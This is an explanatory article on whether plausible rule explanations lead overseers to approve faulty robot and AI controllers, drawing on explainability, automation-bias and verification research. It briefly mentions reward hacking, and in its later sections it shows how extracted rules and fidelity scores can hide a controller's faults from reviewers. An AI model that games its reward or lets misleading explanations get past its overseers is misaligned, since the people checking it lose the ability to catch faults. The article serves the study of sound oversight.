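# Do plausible rule explanations lead people to approve faulty controllers?

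## Controllers, rule explanations and wrongful approval

A controller, also called a policy, is the part of an automated system that chooses an action in each situation. A thermostat has a very small one that turns the heat on below 19 degrees. Warehouse robots, self-driving cars and software agents that book travel or edit files have larger ones. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) define a policy in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* as a function from what a system can observe to the actions it can take.

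A programmer can write that function by hand, train a neural network to imitate recorded demonstrations, or let a network learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the last two cases, nobody writes the logic down. The trained network takes in the current observation and outputs a probability for each possible action, and the system takes the most likely one. A reader can't interpret the numbers the network computes in between. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes another method, synthesis, in which a user states the wanted behaviour in a formal language and software builds a program that meets the statement by construction.

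All of these can produce a bad controller. A trained controller may collect reward without doing the job its designers intended, which is called reward hacking. A hand-written or synthesised one may do exactly what its author asked for when the author asked for the wrong thing. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's observation that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from mistakes in carrying them out. So before a controller goes into use, someone, the overseer, has to decide whether to approve it. The overseer might be an engineer signing off a fleet of robots or a householder who has just reprogrammed one.

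Machines can do part of the checking. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed roughly 150 ways of checking robot policies. They found that automatic checks against fixed criteria take few resources and are repeatable, but their results hold only where the criteria, the robot's picture of its surroundings and the assumed physics fit the real task. Human judgement takes more resources and is sometimes inconsistent, but it comes closest to assessing whether the task's purpose was met. Some developers still rely on it directly. In the survey *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), 20 per cent of 37 respondents reported manually inspecting or reviewing their system models, compared with 30 per cent for testing and 24 per cent for simulation.

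An overseer cannot usefully read a neural network, so developers and researchers offer shorter explanations. A rule explanation describes a controller as if-then rules, a decision tree or a set of logical constraints. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, say that such a summary of the whole system is useful for validating it before it starts making decisions without human involvement. The worry is that overseers will approve a faulty controller merely because the rules sound sensible.

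### Rules that run the system and rules that describe it

Sometimes the rules are the controller. If the programmer's code makes the robot brake for any obstacle within 2 metres, an overseer who reads that line is reading part of the controller itself, provided the copy is current and no other code overrides it. In other cases, someone extracts the rules afterwards from a controller that works quite differently, so the rules only approximate it, well or badly.

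In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) derived rules to explain the behaviour of robots in a simulated warehouse. They trained two agents to fetch shelves and recorded what each agent observed and did. They then translated the observations into simple statements ("a shelf due for delivery lies one cell to the north") and had a solver search for the shortest set of rules that accounted for the actions. One of these rules was to move forward when the agent was carrying nothing and a shelf due for delivery was one cell to the north. The researchers called the rules human-readable and "apparently, meaningful", and singled out the rule for turning right, which they said seemed to be of high quality.

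They also measured the rules' activation rate, which is roughly the share of an agent's moves that the rules would also have produced from the same observation. It rose from around 8 per cent early in training to a peak of almost 30 per cent. The rule for turning right had read well but turned out to be less reliable, because its activation rate was low. The measure is also lenient: when the rules permit two actions at once, either counts as a match. Many other extraction methods aim directly for a close match and get much closer, so 30 per cent is not typical of the field. But here the people who built the rules could not tell from reading them how well they matched the agents.

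Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the system's output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the system's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that plausibility depends on whether the explanation is convincing, regardless of whether it is faithful or the system was correct.

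Faithfulness is hard to measure. For rules, researchers usually measure fidelity instead, the share of tested situations in which the explanation and the controller give the same output, but two systems can agree on outputs for different reasons. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and their proxies may disagree. Asking people to judge faithfulness does not help because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could do so would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They argue that developers' claims that their systems are inherently interpretable also need to be checked.

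Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, use "plausibility" to mean how likely a user is to accept the model as an explanation. They distinguish this from comprehensibility (how few mistakes a user makes when applying the rules to new cases) and justifiability (how well the rules agree with what the user already knows). For example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is comprehensible but not justifiable.

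Plausible explanations can help people judge a system. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with the system's reasoning, but users would do better with them because the more plausible explanations come with the right answers. Plausible rules would help overseers in the same way if sound controllers tended to come with more plausible rules. They become a problem when faulty controllers come with rules that sound just as good.

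### The warehouse robot

The overseer of a robot that carries goods around a warehouse might read one rule, "If an obstacle is within 2 metres, brake", which sounds reasonable.

A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. If this robot brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 4/4 = 1 metre to stop from 2 m/s, which leaves a metre to spare. From 3 m/s it needs 9/4 = 2.25 metres, which is more than the 2 metres available, so it hits the obstacle at 1 m/s. The rule is safe up to about 2.8 m/s (the square root of 8), or somewhat less if there is any delay between detecting the obstacle and braking.

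The fast robot, the version that travels at 3 m/s, has a faulty controller even though its rule is entirely faithful, since the robot does brake at 2 metres and does so because of the obstacle. An overseer who knows the top speed and the braking rate can find the fault with simple arithmetic, but the rule includes neither number. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a common way of writing specifications, the assumption/guarantee style, in which the system guarantees some properties on the assumption that others hold. In that style, the rule would be "assuming a speed below 2.8 m/s, the robot stops before the obstacle", and the overseer would know to check the speed.

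Another robot, the blind-spot robot, never exceeds 2 m/s, so the rule as written would be safe. But its real controller is a trained network that ignores low-contrast obstacles, such as a grey pallet on a grey concrete floor. The rule is unfaithful to the controller, so an overseer can do all the arithmetic correctly and still approve a robot that drives into pallets. Reading the rule won't expose the fault, but testing might if somebody thinks to include grey pallets.

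Gaps like this one also occur in deployed vehicles. Barmann (2026) reports in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* that Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary, recalled all its vehicles after one apparently drove into a smoke-obscured fire scene on 20 June 2026. An overseer who had read a rule about stopping for emergency scenes would not have learned whether the car could recognise one through smoke.

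Engineers call the two checks at stake verification and validation. NASA defines verification as showing that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as showing that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment.

Kannan and Salado (2025), in *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation*, note that some engineers find slogans like these insufficient, because one can validate the requirements as well as the finished system. If the robots' requirement is "brake within 2 metres", the fast robot passes verification, but the requirement itself fails validation, because meeting it does not keep the robot from hitting things at 3 m/s. The blind-spot robot has a good requirement but fails verification. Reading a rule explanation can at best settle whether the rule would be good enough if it were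 true. Establishing whether it is true takes other evidence, so an overseer who approves a controller based on the rule alone is trusting that the rule is true.

### Counting wrongful approvals

Whatever the overseer reads, the decision has four possible results.

| | Overseer approves | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound controller** | Correct approval | Wrongful rejection |
| **Faulty controller** | Wrongful approval | Correct rejection |

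The wrongful approval rate is the share of faulty controllers (bottom row) that overseers approve, and the correct approval rate is the share of sound controllers (top row) that they approve. If an overseer approves 45 of 50 sound controllers and 30 of 50 faulty ones, the correct approval rate is 90 per cent and the wrongful approval rate is 60 per cent.

The same overseer is right 65 times in 100, but this figure doesn't separate wrongful approvals from wrongful rejections. Someone who approves everything in a batch of 95 sound controllers and 5 faulty ones is right 95 per cent of the time, despite approving every faulty one. The wrongful approval rate is not enough on its own either, because an overseer can reduce it to zero by rejecting everything. Psychologists therefore use the approval rates for both sound and faulty controllers to calculate sensitivity (d′), which measures how well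 someone tells the two apart, and response bias (c), which measures a general tendency to approve or reject.

Lakkaraju and Bastani's definition of a misleading explanation fits this table. An explanation misleads if the user's decision about whether to trust the system differs from the correct decision, which covers both wrongful approval and wrongful rejection. A faithful explanation can therefore mislead. The fast robot's rule misleads any overseer who reads it and signs off without doing the arithmetic.

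### Three questions in one

Whether plausible rules lead people to approve faulty controllers is really three questions, and each needs its own comparison:

- Do overseers miss faults when they read rules?
- Do they miss more faults than they would without the rules?
- If so, is the plausibility of the rules the cause?

To test whether readers miss faults, an experimenter needs controllers already known to be sound or faulty, so that they can compare how often readers of the rules approve each kind. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) report such a study in *STL*. They asked 62 people whether rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for constraints over time, would always lead a simulated team to win a game of capture the flag. Every participant saw rules in some form, so the results can help show whether people miss faults while reading rules, but not whether the rules made them miss more.

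To know the right answers in advance, an experimenter has to pick a goal simple enough to check by computer, such as winning a game. Real overseers have vaguer goals. Hurley and colleagues, who used a similar game, concede that their task could therefore count as verification, but they argue that people who cannot validate a controller against a simple goal will probably do worse with a complex one. That seems reasonable, though real overseers also know their own warehouse far better than a volunteer knows an invented game.

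Testing whether rules add to the errors requires a control group. Both groups should judge the same controllers from the same basic evidence, perhaps a video of ten runs, and only one group should also get the rules. If people who read the rules approve 60 per cent of the faulty controllers and the others approve 80 per cent, the rules have helped, even though their readers still miss most of the faults. The effect could also differ by type of fault. The fast robot's rule includes the 2-metre figure needed for the arithmetic, but the blind-spot robot's rule is falsely reassuring and may stop the overseer from asking for more tests.

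Showing that plausibility causes the wrongful approvals is harder still. People might approve a faulty controller because they tend to accept automated output instead of checking it themselves (automation bias), or because having any explanation makes them feel they understand more than they do (the illusion of explanatory depth). Either could happen with rules that don't sound especially plausible. So the experimenter has to vary how plausible the rules sound while keeping the controller and the rules' accuracy the same. For example, suppose the distance to an obstacle and the strength of an infrared echo always change together in the robot's tests. A rule about distance and a rule about echo strength then predict its braking equally well, but most people would find the distance rule more natural.

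If overseers approve more faulty robots with the distance rule, its plausibility is a likely cause. But the echo rule may also be harder to follow, so the experimenter should have readers apply both rules to new situations and count the mistakes, which is how Fürnkranz and colleagues define comprehensibility. The test also needs sound robots, because a natural-sounding rule might raise approvals of sound and faulty robots by the same amount. That would mean the rule made overseers more willing to approve robots in general, but no worse at telling sound ones from faulty ones.

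## Psychology experiments on felt understanding and deference to machines

Psychologists have studied the illusion of explanatory depth and automation bias in experiments involving zippers, cockpits, photocopiers and loan applications. None of these experiments asked people to approve or reject a controller, so they only suggest predictions about overseers. Those predictions conflict on which faults overseers will miss and on what would help.

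### Zippers and sewing machines

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). As *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, participants learned to use a seven-point scale and then rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, work. Next they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings dropped when they rated themselves again. People overestimated themselves more on mechanisms than on facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (how to cook pasta).

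Part of Rozenblit and Keil's explanation is that people who can name a device's parts, or say what it does, mistake this for knowing how the parts produce the result. Everyday English also blurs this distinction. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker. That person wants operating instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves.

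A rule explanation makes this mix-up easy. "If an obstacle is within 2 metres, brake" reads like a procedure, and people judge their grasp of procedures fairly well. An overseer who claims to understand the rule is right. But the overseer is approving a machine with sensors, a network and brakes, and the illusion would be to carry confidence in the rule over to the machine. If that happens, it should help to make overseers write out, step by step, how the robot gets from "pallet ahead" to "standing still". With the fast robot, they would notice that their account is missing the speed and braking rate. With the blind-spot robot, they might get stuck on how the robot detects the pallet.

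Newer experiments support the basic effect but suggest that remedy is less precise. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports three preregistered studies with 607 people. In the first, some participants explained devices (a zipper, a sewing machine, a tachometer) and others explained procedures (tying a tie, driving from Bamberg to Nuremberg, cooking pasta). Self-ratings of understanding fell for the devices but did not fall significantly for the procedures. Across all three studies, the fall for devices was medium to large.

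Körner and colleagues also had five trained judges score the written explanations on the same scale, which shows whether people knew less than they had first thought. In the third study, people did know less: they first rated themselves 4.22 on average, but the judges gave their explanations 2.92. In the second study, people lowered their self-ratings from 3.38 to 3.13, even though the judges gave their explanations about 3.5. A drop in self-rating is therefore weak evidence that the first rating was inflated.

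The same researchers checked an older theory that abstract thinking produces the illusion. They analysed the p-values from the six studies behind the theory and found no evidential value. They also found no reliable link in their own data. Whether participants felt powerful made little difference, which is mildly reassuring about overseers with the authority to approve controllers.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports a more awkward result, that trying to explain one item also lowers people's ratings of their understanding of other items. On the usual account, trying to explain a zipper exposes the gaps in one's knowledge of zippers. Participants rated six items, explained one, and then re-rated all six. In the second experiment, with 327 people, ratings fell by 0.36 points for the explained item and 0.44 points for the others. They also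 fell by 0.19 points in a control group that typed out a description of a bedroom. In the third experiment, which mixed devices with snow, earthquakes, trade and immigration, ratings fell by 0.21 points for the explained item, 0.42 for the others and 0.15 in the control group. Fewer people finished in the explaining groups than in the control groups, which may have skewed the comparison, although the effects were smaller in the experiment with more drop-out.

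Explaining one thing seems to make people humbler about things in general. An overseer who has just failed to explain the fast robot might become warier of every robot in the batch, including the sound ones, without noticing that the top speed is missing.

### Loan predictions

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, applied the test to AI explanations. Their participants played private lenders on a fictional lending website, where a machine-learning model predicted each borrower's risk of default. The explanations were feature attributions, not rules. A table of 16 loan requests showed facts about each borrower in red cells if they had raised the predicted risk and in blue cells if they had lowered it.

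Forty people did the study with a moderator present, and 107 crowd workers did it alone. They explored the table, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved, tried to predict its output for new cases, and then saw how many they had got right. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The crowd workers also rated it at the start, after seeing the predictions without explanations.

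| Average self-rating | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After trying to predict the model | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants answered an average of 2.85 of the test's eight questions correctly with a moderator and 2.66 alone, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing. Their wrong answers were also closer to the correct ones than guesses would be, so they had learned something, but far less than a rating of 4.75 suggests. On the researchers' scale, a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of each feature.

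People working alone spent 3.8 minutes on the explanations, compared with 9.8 minutes for the moderated group. Writing an account of the model lowered the moderated group's confidence but barely affected that of the people working alone. Chromik and colleagues infer that self-explanation only corrects people who are willing to put in the effort. If they are right, adding a box marked "describe how the controller works" to an approval process won't correct reviewers who put in little effort.

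The design has weaknesses. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the rise from 4.33 to 4.75 may reflect extra time as well as the explanations. The large drop at the end came after participants learned that most of their answers were wrong, which would lower anyone's confidence, whether or not they had overestimated their understanding. One finding still applies to overseers. In both groups, average confidence fell after participants saw the correct answers, but not after they tried to predict the model. An overseer who has read the blind-spot robot's rule will readily predict that it brakes for a grey pallet, and only a test run would correct the prediction.

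### Errors in a simulated cockpit

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion of understanding could grow when people believe that a source knows more than it does. This resembles automation bias, which researchers first studied in aviation. But people with automation bias leave the checking to the machine and need not feel that they understand anything.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator, and half of them had the aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. Both groups could also see the ordinary instruments, which were always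 right.

The experimenters made the aid fail in two ways. Sometimes it did not announce an event that the instruments showed, and a participant who missed the event made an error of omission. At other times it recommended something that the instruments and the participant's training contradicted, and a participant who followed the recommendation made an error of commission. People with the aid made both kinds of error. They missed more than a third of the events that the aid failed to announce, while people without the aid missed only about 3 per cent of the same events.

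*Automation*, a report from the same research programme, compared groups with and without the aid on the same events, so the omissions came from having the aid and not from a general tendency to lose attention. The aid modestly improved performance on all the other events.

Rules could have the same mixed effect on approvals. Suppose reading rules lets overseers catch 20 faulty robots they would otherwise have approved, but also leads them to skip tests that would have caught 5 others. Wrongful approvals fall by 15 overall, but the rules caused 5 of those that remain.

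An overseer makes an error of omission by never asking for a test with grey pallets, because contrast doesn't appear in the rules. An error of commission would be approving the blind-spot robot because, according to the rule, it brakes, even after watching a video in which it hits a pallet. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared solo performers with two-person crews, and trained some of them about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and crews were as prone to both as people working alone. If that carries over, a warning not to trust the rules blindly would help overseers who already have contrary evidence. It would do little for those who never look for any, and requiring a second signature wouldn't help them either.

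Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained these results in terms of attention in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). In their account, people watch an automated system less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. Each time the system works, skipping the check has no bad consequences, so they check even less. They reviewed evidence of this in both experts and novices and concluded that practice doesn't eliminate it. They were also more pessimistic than Skitka's team about training and instructions. Even people who check sometimes discount the contradictory reading, or look straight at it without taking it in.

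The cockpit experiments fit some readers of rules better than others. A pilot has minutes or seconds and several things to do at once, while an engineer reviewing a controller may have an uninterrupted afternoon. If competing tasks cause automation bias, that engineer should show less of it. The fit is better for someone who approves dozens of controllers a week, nearly all of them sound. The cockpit aid also recommended actions, whereas a rule explanation only describes a controller. Readers may treat a tidy description as a recommendation to approve, but these experiments can't show that.

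In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), Giuseppe Romeo and Daniela Conti reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025. They found that attention and excessive trust explain only part of automation bias, and that professional expertise, knowledge of AI and the effort needed to verify an answer also affect it. They warn that explanations that are too technical, too demanding or misleading can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. By that reasoning, a bad rule explanation could worsen the bias it is meant to correct.

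### Longer rules and better stories

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim studied how rules sound to people, which neither line of research so far covers. They collected about 3,000 judgements from crowd workers, who said which of two rules they found more plausible. A computer had learned the rules from data on subjects such as mushrooms and traffic accidents. The workers showed no strong preference for shorter rules, although developers usually assume that people prefer them. In some subject areas, the workers weakly preferred the longer ones.

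The researchers connect this with the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together as more probable than one of them alone. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment (1983), participants read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned with social justice. About 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but the extra detail makes a better story.

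Extra conditions could similarly make a robot's rule seem better than it is. "If an obstacle is within 2 metres and directly ahead, brake" sounds more carefully thought out than the version without "and directly ahead". But the added condition makes the robot brake in fewer situations, and it would not brake for a worker about to step in from the side.

Preferring a longer rule can be reasonable, though. Adding a detail to a claim about Linda can't make the claim more probable, but adding a condition to the "if" part of a rule can make the "then" part right more often, because the rule now leaves out cases where it would have failed. A reader who prefers the longer rule may be responding to this gain in accuracy. The fallacy also depends on wording. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer (1999) found that far fewer people commit it when they estimate how many women in a group like Linda are bank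 tellers, instead of how probable it is that she is one. An overseer who reads "in 940 of 1,000 test runs" might therefore reason better than one who reads "probably".

Giving people statistics about a rule doesn't solve every problem. Fürnkranz and colleagues told some participants how often each rule was right when it applied (its confidence) and how many cases it covered (its support). These participants took account of the confidence but largely ignored the support. An overseer might therefore be as impressed by a braking rule that held in 19 of 20 encounters with obstacles as by one that held in 1,900 of 2,000, even though the smaller test could easily have included no grey pallets.

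Tomáš Kliegr, Štěpán Bahník and Fürnkranz later reviewed 20 cognitive biases that could distort how people read rules. They mostly applied results from other areas of psychology, and said that experiments with machine-learned rules were still needed.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence that plausibility affects agreement. The researchers controlled what a supposed model displayed, so that its explanations either matched people's intuitions about the task or did not. Participants agreed with the model's prediction more often when the explanation matched, and also when the researchers had removed the information that participants' intuitions depended on. Intuition therefore leads people to accept explanations that fit it, but also gives them grounds to reject ones that don't. An overseer who knows nothing about warehouses lacks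 those grounds and may accept whatever rules they are shown.

Chen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that an explanation derived from a model can show people how the model decides, but can help them recognise where it is wrong only if they already know something about the task. The fast robot fits this argument closely. An overseer can learn from the braking rule exactly when the robot brakes, but needs their own knowledge to recognise that 2 metres is too short at 3 m/s.

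### Reasons without content

People may respond to being given any reason at all, almost regardless of what the rule says. Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tested this in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978) by having an experimenter ask to jump ahead of people at a photocopier. The experimenter gave no reason, a real one (being in a rush) or an empty one (having to make copies). When the favour was small, 60 per cent agreed without a reason, 94 per cent with the real reason and 93 per cent with the empty one.

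Retellings of the experiment often leave out the result for large favours, where the empty reason stopped working. Only 24 per cent of people agreed without a reason and 24 per cent with the empty one, compared with 42 per cent for the real reason. In a partial replication, Valerie Folkes (1985) also found that compliance depended on what the reason was, which suggests that people were listening.

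Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that recommended meals with a real explanation, an empty one or none. Those who got empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who got real ones. However, with only 30 people across three groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and people who say they trust a system may not follow its recommendations.

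The equivalent for a controller would be an empty rule such as "If the conditions for braking hold, brake". If overseers approved as many faulty robots after reading that as after reading the 2-metre rule, then the plausible content of the 2-metre rule would not explain their approvals. Langer's results suggest this might happen with a routine software update that someone approves with little thought. For a fleet of robots that could injure people, they imply that an empty rule would lead to no more approvals than no rule at all.

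### Explanations and apparent competence

*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the case of a faulty controller with a reassuring explanation. It tested whether explanations help people find a defect in an AI system. The researchers used systems that answer questions about pictures and give a one-sentence reason, and created the defect by showing them some of the pictures in greyscale. Participants saw all the pictures in colour and didn't know about the change. The researchers included only pictures that a system got right in colour and wrong in greyscale, so every wrong answer had the same known cause.

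Half of the 160 participants saw only the system's answers, and the other half also saw the explanations. Each person judged 32 items, rating from 1 to 5 whether the system could recognise colours, shapes and materials, whether it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall.

The researchers expected the explanations to reveal the defect, so that ratings for colour recognition would fall or at least not rise. When the answers were wrong, these ratings rose, as did all the others. Depending on the system and the set of pictures, average ratings were about 0.2 to 0.6 points higher for colour recognition and 0.3 to 0.45 points higher for overall competence. The explanations could have this effect by naming colours the system could not see. One system, given a greyscale picture, answered that the season was autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". The researchers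 suspect that such systems guess colours from the question or the context, which hides their inability to recognise them.

Sieker and colleagues call this an illusion of competence, but the effect was modest. Participants could see that the answers were wrong, and although explanations raised their ratings, the averages stayed below the midpoint of the scale. Part of the rise may have been deserved, since a system that mentions two metal spheres has shown some grasp of shape and material, but this doesn't justify higher ratings for colour.

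These participants could see from the picture that it wasn't autumn, but an overseer often has no such evidence of a mistake. Someone who reads the blind-spot robot's rule has no failed run to look at unless a test happened to include a grey pallet. If an explanation improves people's opinion of a system even when its mistake is in plain view, it could plausibly improve it more when the mistake is hidden, although Sieker's team didn't test that.

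### Where the predictions differ

All of these accounts allow rules to increase wrongful approvals. They disagree about when.

| Suspected cause | Wrongful approvals should rise most when | They should fall when |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of explanatory depth | the overseer mistakes grasping a simple rule for grasping the machine | the overseer predicts what the robot will do and then sees the result |
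| Automation bias | the rules come from an automated tool and the overseer is busy | the overseer has time to check other evidence, and uses it |
| Plausibility | the rule matches what the overseer already believes | the same behaviour appears in less natural terms |
| Having any reason at all | the decision seems minor | a mistake would obviously be costly |

If automation bias causes wrongful approvals, telling the overseer that a colleague wrote the rules, rather than a piece of software, should reduce them even though the wording stays the same. If plausibility is the cause, the wording should matter and the author should make little difference, so the infrared-echo rule would lead to fewer approvals than the distance rule. For the illusion of explanatory depth, a rule has to be simple enough to give a feeling of understanding but needn't match anything the reader already believed. A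 simple, odd rule, such as braking whenever the echo exceeds 40 units, could produce the illusion without being plausible.

The accounts also make different predictions about sound robots. If overseers accept any reason, or if explanations make every system look more competent, overseers who read rules should approve more sound robots as well as more faulty ones. Their response bias (c) would shift towards approval, and their sensitivity (d′) could stay the same. Affirmation bias, the general tendency to answer yes when checking a specification, would produce a similar pattern. Omission errors should instead reduce sensitivity, because overseers would stop looking for the evidence that distinguishes the blind-spot robot from a sound robot with the same rule. If overseers approve robots because their rules seem plausible, the effect on sensitivity depends on whether the sound controllers in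 the batch have more natural rules than the faulty ones.

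## Formal analysis: how rules can read well while the controller is faulty

An overseer with none of these biases could still approve a faulty controller because its rules sound sensible. The rules may be accurate but have bad consequences that nobody worked out, as with the fast robot. Or they may only approximate the controller and leave out the faulty part, as with the blind-spot robot.

### True rules with bad consequences

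A rule gives an action for a situation, but each action also affects the situation the controller faces next. Suppose every robot in a warehouse follows the rule "If another robot is in the way, wait". The rule is sensible and the robots follow it exactly, but when two meet head-on in a narrow aisle, both wait forever. To find this fault, an overseer has to picture two robots following the rule at once.

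In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) give a precise way to state what a program should do over time. They treat a run as an endless sequence of states, with the last state repeated if the program stops. A property is a set of acceptable runs, and a program has the property only if every run it can produce is in the set. An overseer therefore has to consider every run the rules permit, from every starting position and whatever the surroundings might do.

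A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the robot hitting an obstacle. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every shelf reaching its destination. In Alpern and Schneider's formal definitions:

- *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*. Once the robot has hit the obstacle, nothing it does later undoes the collision.
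- *P* is a liveness property if every possible beginning has some continuation that puts the whole run in *P*. However late the shelf is, it could still arrive.

"Defining Liveness" (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) proves that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. An overseer usually needs both, since a robot that never moves avoids collisions but also never completes its task.

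One good run proves little about either the safety property or the liveness property. A collision disproves the safety property, but a run without a collision shows only that this run was safe. No finite run can disprove the liveness property, because the shelf might still arrive later. Engineers can avoid that problem by setting a deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety property because a missed deadline is a bad event at a definite moment.

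Watching more runs helps an overseer detect failures, but slowly. If a controller failed in 5.8 per cent of runs, an overseer who watched 50 random runs would still see no failures about one time in 20.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found a fault of this sort in a controller small enough to read. It played a one-player version of the video game Pong, in which a ball bounces off the walls and the player loses if the ball gets past the paddle at the bottom. The controller was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, so each path through the tree is an if-then rule. The tree had only 31 nodes (tests and actions) and played perfectly in trials. The researchers then used a program called Z3 to find a starting position from which the tree would lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen,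 the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it.

That tree was itself the controller, so every rule in it was true of the controller. But the swinging develops over many steps, so a reader could understand each test and still not foresee it.

### Extracting a tree from a network

Bastani and colleagues extracted the tree from a neural network with a method they call VIPER. Later researchers often use VIPER or compare their own methods with it.

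The simplest way to extract a tree is to record what the network does in many situations and fit a tree to the records. But a tree fitted this way makes small mistakes, which lead it into situations that the network never got into and the records don't cover. An earlier method, DAGGER, deals with this by also collecting examples from the tree's own play. VIPER adds a weighting for how much is at stake:

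1. Let the network play, and record each state together with the action the network takes.
2. Fit a tree to a sample of the records, drawing high-stakes states more often.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the collection and go back to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

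The stakes in a state *s* are *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*), where the minimum is over actions *a*. *V*(*s*) is the total future reward if the network plays on from *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total if the player takes action *a* first and the network then takes over. The stakes are therefore the most reward that one wrong move could lose. They are close to zero when the ball is far away and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle.

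The weighting makes the trees much smaller. Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 769 nodes with VIPER, and one of 7,967 with DAGGER, to get a perfect score on Atari Pong.

Even a perfect score doesn't mean that the tree and the network behave alike. In the one-player game, the network did not lose from the starting position where the tree lost, although the researchers could not rule out that the network had other faults. An overseer who judged the network by the tree would have rejected it for a fault it didn't have. If the tree instead lacked a fault that the network had, the overseer would wrongly approve the network.

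### How fidelity can hide a fault

As a formula, the fidelity of extracted rules is:

fidelity = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[*E*(*s*ᵢ) = *π*(*s*ᵢ)]

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the tested states, *π*(*s*) is the controller's action in state *s*, and *E*(*s*) is the action that the rules predict. The bracket is 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. When actions are continuous, like a steering angle, exact matches are rare, so researchers measure the size of the error instead. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) use the mean squared difference between the two actions.

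The formula weights every tested state equally. Suppose a robot's test runs contain 10,000 states, and in 50 of them the robot fails to brake for a grey pallet. Rules under which the robot brakes for every obstacle are wrong in those 50 states. If they match its behaviour in the other 9,950, their fidelity is 99.5 per cent.

A reviewer could check the rules by picking states at random and comparing the predicted action with the real one. Each pick has a 0.995 chance of missing the fault, so 100 picks find it with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the reviewer needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.995), or about 598 picks. (If the reviewer never picks the same state twice, about 580 are enough.)

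Watching whole runs can be worse. If the 10,000 states come from 100 runs of equal length and the robot meets a grey pallet in only one of them, a reviewer who watches 10 random runs has a 10 per cent chance of seeing the fault. If the test site has no grey pallets, the rules can score 100 per cent, and sampling more of the site's records will not reveal the fault.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues point out that recorded runs visit some regions, such as those near the start, far more often than others. Before fitting their rules, they group similar states and sample evenly from the groups, with some random variation. This gives unusual situations more weight, but only if they resemble ones the controller encountered.

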